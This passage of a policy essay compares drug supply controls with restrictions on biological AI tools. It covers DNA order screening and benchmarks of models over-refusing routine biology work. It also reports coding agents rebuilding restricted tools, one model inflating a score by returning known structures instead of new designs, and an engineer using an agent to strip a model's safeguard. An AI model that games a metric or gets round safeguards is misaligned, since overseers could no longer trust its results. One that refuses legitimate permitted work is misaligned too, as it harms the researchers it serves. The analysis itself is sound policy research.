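The two trends could have had separate causes. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) tested this by comparing states. Before the change, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new tablets pushed people toward heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, and they did. States with high and low misuse had nearly identical heroin death rates until 2010, and the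 rates diverged the year after the change. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict where heroin deaths would rise, which points to OxyContin in particular.

Alpert and colleagues estimated that each percentage-point drop in OxyContin misuse caused by the new tablets led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Applied nationally, the estimate implies that the new tablets caused as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The tablets had no net effect on total overdose deaths.

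Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, used a statistical search of monthly figures to find when the trend in heroin deaths changed most clearly. The change came in September 2010, one month after the switch. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks turned downward at that time, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely explanation.

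Evans and colleagues also sorted states into four groups, according to whether heroin deaths and oxycodone use had been high or low before the change. Heroin deaths rose in every group, but most in states where both had been high. Many people there wanted a replacement, and heroin was easy to find. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall. They concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new tablets prevented.

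Some researchers attribute less of the rise in heroin deaths to the new OxyContin tablets. Those deaths had already begun to edge up in 2007. According to *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, falling shipments of all prescription opioids may have mattered more in West Virginia than the new OxyContin, possibly because the state received so much hydrocodone. That would still be substitution, but from a wider range of pills.

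The new tablets might also have stopped some people from ever starting to misuse opioids, as Alpert pointed out to the American Economic Association, though that benefit would take years to appear. However, *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) covered a longer period and found that the change had led illicit drug markets to grow and evolve. A market that expands to serve former OxyContin users can also sell to people who never took it.

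### Online sales after hydrocodone lost its refills

When the DEA ended hydrocodone refills in October 2014, some buyers seem to have turned to illicit online markets, where people buy drugs anonymously with cryptocurrencies. *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids* (Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2018) covers 31 of these markets from September 2013 to July 2016. The researchers used software to copy the listings about every two weeks and estimated sales from customer reviews.

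By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by US sellers. The estimated share without the rule change was 6.7%, and the margins of error around the two figures do not overlap. Sales of prescription sedatives, steroids and stimulants showed no similar change, and neither did sales of prescription opioids by sellers in other countries.

These are shares of sales, so they don't measure how many pills people bought, and the data don't show where the buyers lived. Online purchases could well have replaced only a tiny fraction of the 905 million hydrocodone tablets that pharmacies no longer dispensed.

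The change in which opioids people bought is more worrying. Hydrocodone's share of online opioid sales hardly changed after the rule took effect, and oxycodone sales rose at first. Fentanyl, which is far stronger than either, went from the least purchased of the four main prescription opioids in the summer of 2014 to the second most purchased by July 2016. Martin and colleagues connect this with the "iron law of prohibition", the idea that enforcement pushes illicit markets toward more potent products. New York doctors who turned to older sedatives had also moved some patients to more dangerous drugs, but those patients still had a doctor and a pharmacist.

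### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Congress spent almost two decades trying to keep ephedrine and pseudoephedrine away from methamphetamine makers. A 1988 law regulated the bulk powder but not finished medicines. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets, and laws in 1996 and 2000 restricted larger sales of other products but exempted blister packs. After each law, methamphetamine makers switched to whatever was still unregulated, and many ended up using ordinary cold medicine.

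Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of this medicine a customer could buy and made shops keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most of these states also required identification, and 24 made shops keep a logbook of buyers. A 2006 federal law applied similar rules nationwide.

*Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) used the laws' different starting dates to measure their effect. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. The decline was largest among small laboratories, so domestic production fell by only about 25%.

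People kept using the drug. Dobkin and colleagues found no rise in its price after adjusting for purity, and no significant change in the share of workers or hospital patients who tested positive. Imports from Mexico increased at about the same time and probably replaced the lost production. The laws still did some good by reducing the number of home laboratories, which produce toxic waste and can endanger people nearby.

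The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the number of laboratory incidents also began to rise again after its initial fall. One reason was that buyers split their purchases among several people, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access*. The GAO report also covers the National Precursor Log Exchange, an electronic system for tracking these purchases. Electronic tracking can expose one person who buys from ten pharmacies, but it is less useful when ten people each buy once, because their purchases look like those of ordinary customers.

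An earlier crackdown had worked much better for a while. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) reports that in 1995 the government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine ingredients so severely that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. Producers presumably had no good alternative ready. They eventually recovered, but many people avoided harm in the meantime.

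### When other sources are nearly as good

In all these cases, controlling one source helped only to the extent that the other sources were worse, more expensive or slower. Methamphetamine from Mexico was none of these, so the cold medicine laws did not change consumption.

Suppose the controlled source is worth V to a user and the best alternative is worth W, after accounting for the money, time and risk each involves. If a control adds extra trouble T, the user will switch to the alternative once T exceeds V − W. When the two sources are almost equally good, even a short form may be enough to make the user switch.

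The gap also limits how much harm a control can prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful project has a 10% chance of success with a restricted model and a 6% chance with the best free one. Blocking the restricted model completely would lower the chance to 6%, removing two-fifths of the risk. If the free model improved enough to give a 9% chance, the same control would remove only a tenth of the risk, and honest users would face the same paperwork.

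An honest scientist who is tired of applying for tokens might also switch to a free downloadable tool that is nearly as good, and no developer would then see that work. Someone planning an attack has an even stronger reason to switch, because free tools don't keep logs for a reviewer to read.

A control can still be worthwhile if it only delays misuse until alternatives appear. Open models may match the strongest restricted ones within months, but a restriction that delays misuse by six months gives governments and companies that long to prepare. The 1995 crackdown similarly gave authorities time before methamphetamine makers recovered.

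### Tools anyone can download

Many of the alternatives in biology are free. Developers typically release specialized biology models with open weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, and run the model on their own computer, so per-use limits can't apply. These models are also smaller than the leading chatbots, which makes them easier to share and modify.

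Developers have tested fewer than 2.5% of these models for danger before releasing them, although over 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to do so, according to Righetti, Lukosiute and Black in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

Some developers try to make an open model safer by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on everything else.

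The difference was greatest in the largest models. From the smallest model to the largest, unfiltered models became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Filtered models made only 36% of that improvement, but 99% of the unfiltered models' improvement on other proteins. Scientists who don't work on viruses therefore lost almost nothing, so filtering is far more selective than New York's triplicate forms were.

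The filtering was also easy to undo. Maiwald and colleagues found that a modest amount of further training restored almost all the lost performance. Righetti and colleagues describe an AI engineer with no background in biology who used a coding agent to weaken the same kind of safeguard in another open model over a weekend. Righetti and colleagues thought the resulting risk was probably low, because other public models already did better on the relevant tasks. Filtering one model therefore achieves little when people can download a better, unfiltered one.

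Restricted tools may keep their advantage longest where they depend on data that nobody else has. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, probably cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. But it learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that took decades and about $12 billion to build. With data like that available, three graduate students took four months to build an open model as accurate as AlphaFold's next version. Competitors may soon match clever code, but a large set of unpublished laboratory measurements could be very hard to replace.

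This makes access to sensitive data a natural place for tight control. It is uncertain how much such control would achieve, because some harmful functions may not need new data, and coding agents could help people assemble useful datasets from results scattered across published papers.

### Rebuilding tools from a paper

Even if a developer withholds a tool entirely, someone might build a copy. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by AISI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested whether AI coding agents could re-create selected functions of three biological AI tools, two of them public and one unreleased.

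They used four models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Each agent had 12 hours, the relevant training data and a computer with one graphics processor, but no internet access. In half of the attempts it could read the whole paper describing the tool, and in the other half only the abstract. Each model made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for 72 attempts in all.

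A separate system then scored the new tool against the original on one measure of performance, where 100% meant the two did equally well.

| Tool | What it does | Public? | Average score across models and conditions | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed design tool | Proposes drug-like molecules | No | 99% to 102% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Finds protein sequences that fit a given shape | Yes | 68% to 110% | $19.22 |
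| RFdiffusion3 | Generates new protein structures | Yes | No clear success | $31.24 |

All four models matched or very nearly matched the unreleased tool on the function tested. Claude Opus 5 did best on ProteinMPNN, with a top score of 112.5%. This doesn't mean it built a better tool overall, because the agents could concentrate on the one measure being scored.

The RFdiffusion3 scores show how misleading a single measure can be. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% by returning known protein structures instead of designing new ones. The best score without that shortcut was 60%, and almost all the structures in that attempt were of one simple type. Still, the original developers' training code scored 0% when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours, though it might have done better with more time.

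The successes are limited evidence for several reasons. The unreleased tool was the simplest of the three, and it was built to design drug-like molecules, which is quite different from predicting how a virus escapes immunity. The researchers supplied the training data, which could be the hardest part to get for a hazardous function. The models might also have memorized the two public tools during their own training. An automated check of the transcripts found clear signs of this in 7 of the 72 attempts and weaker signs in 17.

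Publishing less about a tool gave little protection. For ProteinMPNN, agents that saw only the abstract averaged 84.5%, compared with 92.2% for those that saw the full paper. With the other two tools, the full paper made no clear difference.

AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) predicts that agents will get better at rebuilding these tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents could approximate restricted tools from public papers, data and software, which would weaken any policy that relies mainly on restricting access to individual tools.

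Companies that run coding agents could make them refuse this work. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had to leave Claude Fable 5 out of their tests because it refused. But Kimi K3, which has open weights, averaged 92% on ProteinMPNN when given the full paper. A refusal by one company may therefore just send the user to another model. It would also hinder the many scientists who build biology tools for good reasons.

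A developer could run a similar test before deciding to require tokens for a function. The developer would ask coding agents to rebuild the function from public information, then compare the results with the restricted tool and the best open one. If an agent could produce a good copy for $20, tokens would mostly burden honest users. If every attempt failed badly, the restriction would probably be worth more. The developer would have to repeat the test with each new generation of agents, because a function that is hard to copy might become easy within months.

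### Checking the DNA order

A protein design is a file, and a laboratory usually needs DNA that encodes the protein to make it. Many laboratories order their DNA from specialized companies. A company that screens its orders can check a design without knowing which model produced it, so screening is useful against designs from restricted, downloaded and rebuilt tools.

The customer sends the company a DNA sequence. Software compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds no worrying match, the company makes the DNA. Otherwise, staff can examine the sequence more closely, check who the customer is and ask what the DNA is for before they decide whether to fill the order.

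This is similar to filling a prescription. The approval covers one order, and the company checks it before handing over a physical product. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can copy DNA it has already received, so refusing later orders can't undo a mistaken approval.

AI-redesigned proteins are the obvious test for software that looks for resemblance. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs on AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern, split into short fragments. Developers had recently updated all four programs to handle AI designs. Two of them reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters), which exceeds the standard in the US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis. The other two improved after upgrades.

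These results are encouraging, but they cover only redesigns of known dangerous proteins. Better design models could produce proteins that resemble the known ones less and less. Horvitz therefore calls for new kinds of screening. These would probably have to predict what a sequence does, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Substitution can defeat screening too. If one company refuses an order that another would fill just as cheaply and quickly without screening, the refusal achieves very little. This is the best argument for requiring every supplier to screen. The Frontier Model Forum brief cites an open letter from June 2026 that supports mandatory screening and recordkeeping. But a law in one country would leave suppliers elsewhere free to sell without screening, just as US limits on cold medicine did nothing about methamphetamine made in Mexico.

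Records would also help because a DNA company normally sees only its own orders, much as a pharmacy saw only its own prescriptions before states set up shared databases. Screening can't stop harmful written advice or prevent someone from working with biological material they already have.

Model developers could link their checks to DNA orders. A scientist who designed a viral protein with a restricted tool could give the DNA company the number of the token that covered the work. If the screening software flagged the order, the company could ask the developer to confirm that a reviewer had approved the project. Vaccine researchers, whose orders are likely to be flagged often, might then get their DNA sooner, which would give them a reason to choose the restricted tool even when a free one was nearly as good.

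The company would still have to screen the sequence itself, because a scientist could attach a genuine token number to a different design.

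## Costs to legitimate users

Two American drug programs, one for isotretinoin (used for severe acne) and one for clozapine (used for schizophrenia), required pharmacists to get approval from a central system before every dispensing. Neither drug has much of a street market, so nearly everyone these checks delayed was a genuine patient.

### A permission every month

Isotretinoin often clears acne that resists other treatments, but it can cause severe birth defects. Since 2006 the FDA has required the manufacturers to run a program called iPLEDGE. For a patient who could become pregnant, each month of treatment under the original rules went like this:

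1. The patient took a pregnancy test.
2. The doctor counseled the patient, then entered the negative result and the patient's two methods of contraception in the iPLEDGE system.
3. The patient logged in, entered the methods of contraception again and answered questions about the drug's risks.
4. The pharmacist asked the system for authorization and, if it approved, dispensed at most 30 days' supply.

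The patient had seven days from the pregnancy test to collect the tablets, and there were no refills. A patient who missed the first window had to wait 19 days before taking another test to qualify for a second. In late 2023 the FDA told manufacturers to drop that wait and to allow home pregnancy tests during treatment.

It is hard to show that iPLEDGE's requirements prevent pregnancies. The program replaced a looser one in which doctors put a sticker on each prescription to show that they had checked for pregnancy. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure in an integrated health care system* (Shin et al., 2011) compared the two programs among Kaiser Permanente patients in California. It found 3.1 pregnancies exposed to the drug per 1,000 courses of treatment under the sticker program and 2.7 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because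 there were few pregnancies, the study could also have missed a worthwhile benefit.

Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) counted pregnancies reported to the FDA. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, the year iPLEDGE began, and ranged from 218 to 310 a year after 2011. The decline is encouraging, but the counts also depend on how many people took isotretinoin and what share of pregnancies were reported. A new program that asks about pregnancy probably increases reporting at first.

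The results are modest partly because a pregnancy test shows only whether the patient is pregnant that day. It stops someone who is already pregnant from getting more tablets, but most of the risk comes in the next 30 days, when nobody checks. Reviewing a scientist's request has the same weakness, because the reviewer sees only a plan and the scientist may do something else after receiving the token.

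### When the checking system fails

On December 13, 2021, iPLEDGE moved to a new website run by a new contractor. Doctors, pharmacists and patients had to set up their accounts again, and many couldn't get in. Callers to the help line waited for hours. Pharmacists who couldn't get an authorization couldn't dispense the drug, and patients' seven-day windows for filling prescriptions ran out while they waited. The FDA reported a month later that most users had regained access.

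The clozapine program had also changed systems that November, with similar trouble. The FDA quickly let pharmacists dispense clozapine without an authorization but kept the isotretinoin check in force. The different choices make some sense, because a patient who suddenly stops clozapine can become psychotic again, while the main harm from missing a month of isotretinoin is acne.

An AI developer would have to decide in advance whether to allow any requests when its token server fails. Refusing every request is the safe option against an attacker, who might cause the failure on purpose. But a laboratory partway through an experiment could lose samples that took weeks to prepare. The developer could let each established project finish its current task using a small emergency allowance, kept on a separate server, and refuse all new tasks until the main system came back.

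### Clozapine and the blood test

Clozapine can help the roughly one-third of people with schizophrenia who have not responded to other drugs. It also lowers the risk of suicide. In a small number of patients, it causes severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. For decades, American patients therefore had to have a blood test before each new supply. They were tested weekly for six months and every two weeks for the next six, about 39 tests in the first year, and then monthly for as long as they took the drug.

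Myles and colleagues (2018) pooled earlier studies and estimated that 0.9% of patients on clozapine developed severe neutropenia and that 0.013%, about 1 in 7,700, died of it. Testing probably kept the number of deaths down. The risk peaked after about a month and was very small after a year, but patients in their tenth year of treatment were still giving blood every month to check for it.

Few of the people who might benefit from clozapine get it. Olfson and colleagues (2016) found that only about 5% of Medicaid patients with schizophrenia who took antipsychotics were on clozapine. The required blood tests can't be the whole reason, because the share ranged from about 2% in Louisiana to nearly 16% in South Dakota under the same federal rule. Clozapine also has other serious side effects, and many psychiatrists have little experience with it. But weekly tests and a separate reporting system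 give a hesitant doctor one more reason to choose another drug.

The FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 in November 2024 that the clozapine program was no longer necessary. The agency stopped expecting doctors and pharmacists to take part in February 2025 and formally ended the program in June. It concluded that, without the program, clozapine's benefits would still outweigh the risk of neutropenia, and that ending it would reduce the burden on the health system and improve access. The FDA still recommends the blood tests. It removed only the requirement that a central system receive proof of a test before the pharmacist could dispense the drug.

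Dropping the requirement for proof of testing was reasonable for clozapine because doctors and patients both want to avoid neutropenia, so most will do the test anyway. Someone planning an attack with a biology model has no such reason to follow good advice, so a developer can't simply copy the FDA's solution. Like the FDA, though, it could review after some years whether each check is still useful, and drop those that only made careful people document precautions they would have taken anyway.

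### Patients whom clinics turned away

A patient who needs a new prescription every month also needs a doctor willing to keep writing it. For *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids*, Lagisetty and colleagues (2019) telephoned 194 Michigan clinics that were taking new patients and asked about an invented patient who took opioids for long-term pain. About 41% said their practitioners would not prescribe opioids to this patient, and another 17% wanted more information before deciding. The patient's insurance made no clear difference, but larger clinics were more willing than small ones.

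The clinics turned the patient away by phone, without examining them. The study doesn't show why, and by 2019 doctors had many reasons to be wary of opioids. But prescribing them had come to involve recurring work and legal risk, which a clinic could avoid entirely by declining the patient.

A university biosafety committee could do the same. If approving requests for a restricted model brought paperwork and possible blame, and refusing brought neither, some committees would stop accepting requests about dangerous viruses. These refusals would never appear in a developer's records, because no one would have submitted a request. The developer could find them only by asking scientists, or by letting scientists use another reviewer when their own institution won't review requests.

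Other patients kept their doctors but had their doses reduced. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli et al., 2021) followed 113,618 patients who had taken a stable and fairly high dose for a year. Patients whose doses were then cut by at least 15% had 9.3 episodes of overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among the others, and 7.6 mental health crises, compared with 3.3. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 68% higher and the rate of mental health crises more than twice as high, and faster cuts were associated with higher rates.

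Doctors may have cut doses for patients who were already getting into trouble, which would make the cuts look more harmful than they were. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to treat ending a long-standing supply like never starting one. A scientist who loses access to a model won't go into withdrawal, but a laboratory that has planned a year of experiments around a tool loses much more from a sudden refusal than one that never had it. Unless there are signs of misuse, an issuer that doesn't intend to renew a grant could say so one task in advance.

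### Research on anthrax and Ebola

Scientists who work with the most dangerous germs have faced strict access rules for more than two decades. After the September 11 attacks and the mailing of anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed laws that tightened control of "select agents", a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. An institution that holds one must register with the government and keep an inventory, and the FBI must screen each person who will have access. These approvals give standing access for up to three years. However, each transfer of an agent to another laboratory needs its own authorization, which expires after 30 days.

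In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues looked for harm to research from the two laws. They examined papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium not covered by the select agent rules, for comparison.

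Select agent research grew on most measures, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. It did not become concentrated in a few well-connected centers, as some had feared it would. American collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but, oddly, fell for anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, even though those projects were less dangerous. Authors also left the select agent field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*.

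The biggest change was that select agent research became two to five times as expensive, measured by papers per million dollars of research funding.

Some of that had causes other than the rules. Federal money for biodefense rose enormously after the anthrax letters, and a field that suddenly receives far more money usually can't increase its output of papers in proportion. Some of the money paid for secure laboratories, or for vaccine development, which yields fewer papers than basic research. The comparison with *Klebsiella* doesn't control for these effects, because *Klebsiella* research didn't receive the biodefense money. Paper counts also don't capture the scientists who chose another subject because of the rules.

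The study can't quantify the burden the rules impose, but it shows how easily growth in use can obscure that burden. If a restricted model were becoming more popular, its developer could report rising use even while each finished project took twice as many staff hours as before. To detect the increase in hours, the developer would have to measure the time scientists spent on applications and waiting, as well as the number of requests it approved.

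### Registering to study a Schedule I drug

Doctors can't prescribe Schedule I drugs, but scientists can study them with a special registration. The applicant sends the DEA a research protocol that states the purpose, the substance, the amount needed, the place and the security arrangements. The DEA passes the protocol to federal health officials, who judge the scientist's qualifications and the merit of the project. A scientist who already had permission to study Schedule II drugs still had to go through this process to study a Schedule I drug.

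The review of research on Schedule I drugs is in many ways the project-level review that a scheme for biological AI capabilities would need, but the many small duties around it burdened researchers. Two buildings on one campus could need separate registrations, and a colleague who joined the project might need another. When the government placed a new substance in Schedule I, scientists who had been studying it lawfully could have to stop and apply for registration.

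Congress eased several of these rules in the HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law in July 2025. The main purpose of the Act was to put fentanyl-related substances permanently in Schedule I, and the research changes answered scientists who feared that this would make them too hard to study. Under the Act:

- a scientist already registered for Schedule I or II research can send the DEA a notice about a qualifying project and start 30 days later
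- a scientist without such a registration should get a decision within 45 days
- colleagues at the same institution can work under one registration, which can also cover nearby sites
- scientists studying a newly listed substance can continue while they apply

The faster route covers only research that certain federal departments conduct or fund, or that is part of a drug trial under FDA rules. Privately funded researchers working outside such a trial must still use the older process.

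A model developer could use the same idea with much shorter waiting periods. An established laboratory that wanted to add another protein of a kind it had already worked on could file a notice and begin, say, an hour later unless a reviewer objected. New laboratories and new kinds of work would still need full review. If the developer later moved a function from its public model into the restricted one, existing users of that function could continue using it while they applied.

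### Fable 5 and the blocked biologists

In AI, the largest burden on honest biologists so far has come from automatic checks on the content of requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately rerouted almost all biology questions to a weaker model, at the time Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards would catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

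That average covers all users and all topics, and most people don't ask a chatbot much about biology. If 1 session in 50 were about biology research and the safeguards interrupted every one of them, they would add only two percentage points to the total. A biologist could therefore be unable to use the model for work at all without raising the average much, and that was roughly the situation. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described reports of harmless requests triggering the safeguards and of some sessions stopping in the middle of a task, and the blocking became a running joke among users.

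Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that its classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in more detail and asking experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new examples and released the update on August 7. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products in the company's tests.

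Most of those who benefited were patients, students and medical staff, who could now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, or get help with clinical tasks, without being switched to the weaker model. Anthropic later described the 85% more narrowly, as the drop for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the company said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

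Mythos was supposed to be the remedy for those professionals, but it arrived slowly. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* stated that the first life scientists had enrolled in an access program run with the US government, and that other researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus models for now. By November, when Mythos 5.2 came out, life scientists could apply for access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

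Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, gives some idea of what the others were missing. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that would attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Outside laboratories tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. A laboratory has to test about eight designs for each success at a 12% rate, but only two at 50%.

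That comparison overstates the loss somewhat. Blocked scientists still had the Opus models and free design tools, and Anthropic didn't give the success rate for Opus in the same test. But molecular design was one of the subjects Fable refused, and cutting laboratory tests by a factor of four would matter to almost anyone who designs molecules.

### How often models refuse ordinary biology

Two sets of tests from 2026 show how widely models differ. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a real hazard. One routine task asked for small proteins that would bind to cobra toxin, a step toward an antivenom. One hazardous task asked for help producing a protein whose sequence was in an attached file. The request didn't mention that the protein was a toxin, so the agent could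 find that out only by analyzing the sequence.

The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, three times on each task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

Most refusals came from a filter that the company runs in front of its model. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. The combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues concluded that the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen" more than to the biology.

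The tests were designed to expose that weakness. The routine tasks contained many alarming words, and the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided them, so a filter that judges requests by their wording was bound to do badly. The results show that such a filter can refuse many legitimate requests and still miss a hazardous one that is carefully worded. They don't mean that a typical biologist would have up to 74% of requests refused. The researchers also stress that the routine tasks were not all perfectly safe, and a cautious company might reasonably refuse some of them.

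Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both kinds of task. The researchers didn't test Fable 5, but at launch Fable sent its blocked questions to Opus 4.8, which they did test. Opus could therefore also refuse a biologist whose question Fable had blocked.

In *RefusalBench*, a second team (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein design questions, changing only the target within each set. In one set, the targets were a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin from a staph bacterium. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same questions ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

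A high refusal rate was a poor sign that a model could tell risky questions from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of risky questions a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of risky questions and 85% of harmless ones scores 0.05, while one that refuses 80% and 5% scores 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh for total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more harmless questions without getting better at detecting risky ones.

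Even the best score on this test would not make a model suitable for a vetted scientist, because the riskiest questions in it are still legitimate research questions. For example, a protein that binds a staph toxin might become a treatment for it. Refusing such questions may be appropriate for a public chatbot, but an approved laboratory needs answers to them.

Results from *BioTIER*, the other benchmark of biology refusals, are less bleak. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that overcautious models mostly refused questions closely related to dangerous knowledge, and answered questions about ordinary biology. If so, developers could fix much of the problem by deciding more carefully which questions to refuse, as Anthropic tried to do in August. Models also change quickly. LatchBio, one of the two organizations behind *BioSecBench-Refusal*, later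 found that Grok 4.6 did better than any model it had tested before at refusing disguised hazards while completing routine work.

In a per-use scheme, a valid token should switch off the word filter for the work it covers. Otherwise, a scientist with a token for work on cobra toxin could still have the request blocked, and would have filled in an extra form without gaining access. The developer could keep a narrower check for requests outside the approved terms, and should restore the use to the token if that check blocks a request by mistake.

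### The case for caution

Anthropic has publicly defended its broad block. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could beat experts at some very complex biology tasks and could give an attacker abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. The company also says that an attacker can pass off dangerous work as ordinary research, which sometimes involves pathogens and toxins. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Because a mistake could be catastrophic, Anthropic chose the broad block even though it would frustrate biologists.

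Anthropic also points out that it would otherwise have had to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. That is a good argument for the launch, because biologists kept the models they already had and everyone else gained a better one. It is a weaker argument for leaving professional biology blocked long afterwards, because by then access depended on how fast Anthropic could vet people, and a delay harmed only the biologists.

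OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly acknowledges, in less detail, that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". It describes the safeguards as a conservative approach that puts safety first.

How much caution makes sense depends on a few quantities that can be set side by side. Let q be the share of blocked requests that come from attackers, H the harm of a successful attack, Δ the amount by which an answer raises the chance of that attack, and c the cost of blocking an honest request. Blocking is worthwhile when:

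q × Δ × H > (1 − q) × c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would do $1 trillion of harm, that answering one request from an attacker raises the chance of it by 1 in a million, and that blocking an honest scientist costs $50. Answering an attacker then does $1 million of expected harm, so blocking is worthwhile if at least 1 request in 20,000 comes from an attacker. Developers feel justified in blocking so much because of calculations like this.

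If a free model could give the attacker almost the same answer, so that the restricted one raises the chance of an attack by only 1 in 100 million, the expected harm drops to $10,000. Blocking is then worthwhile only if at least about 1 request in 200 comes from an attacker, which is hard to believe of people asking about protein stability. To justify a block, the developer therefore has to show both that a catastrophe would be terrible and that its model adds something an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic asserts that Fable 5 does add something, and at the launch in June it could well have been right.

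The cost c also needs closer examination, because fifty dollars might cover a student's wasted half hour but not a vaccine project that stalls for a month during an outbreak.

### Who bears the burden

Getting the same approval takes more staff time per person at a small laboratory than at a large company. Suppose it takes 40 hours to apply, write the security policies and name the responsible officers. That works out to six minutes per scientist at a company with 400 scientists and ten hours at a laboratory with four. The company probably had most of the policies already. It also has lawyers to read the terms and an account representative at the developer. OpenAI limits its special access program to selected institutions with a service agreement, and tells applicants to contact their account representative.

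Independent researchers often can't apply. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists, which offers 10,000 seats, requires a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Any researcher may apply for its separate grants of up to $50,000 in credits, but the credits don't give access to blocked biology capabilities. A retired virologist, or a founder who hasn't yet raised money, has no institution to vouch for them. The rule has some justification, since an institution can supervise its staff. But it excludes people for lacking an employer, which is little evidence of whether they are dangerous.

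Scientists outside the United States have had to wait longer for access. GPT-Rosalind was open only to American companies for its first two months. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, while Anthropic worked with the government on extending access to domestic and foreign partners. A laboratory in Kenya or Brazil that studies a local outbreak could need a restricted model more urgently than most American laboratories do, but it will usually find it harder to prove its legitimacy to a reviewer in California who has never heard of it.

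Reviewers' prejudices may add to the burden on some legitimate users, as doctors' prejudices seem to have done in New York, where patients in mostly Black and Hispanic neighborhoods lost appropriate prescriptions more often. No AI developer appears to have published its approval rates by country, type of institution or size of laboratory. Developers could easily compile these rates because the applications already contain the information.

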